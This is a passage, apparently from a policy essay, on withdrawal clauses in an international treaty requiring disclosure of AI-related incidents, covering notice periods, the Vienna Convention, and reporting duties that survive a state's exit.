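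A disclosure treaty has less need for an end date because it doesn't hold back anyone's technology. Its members are more likely to leave after an embarrassment, for example when a government would rather not explain what one of its developers did to a foreign hospital. A one-year notice period would stop a state from leaving to avoid a report due within 72 hours. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving normally doesn't cancel obligations that arose while the state was a member, but drafters could remove any doubt by stating that these include incident reports. If the United States were leaving and an American developer discovered a break-in on the last day of the notice period, the United States would still have to make sure that the victim's government was told.
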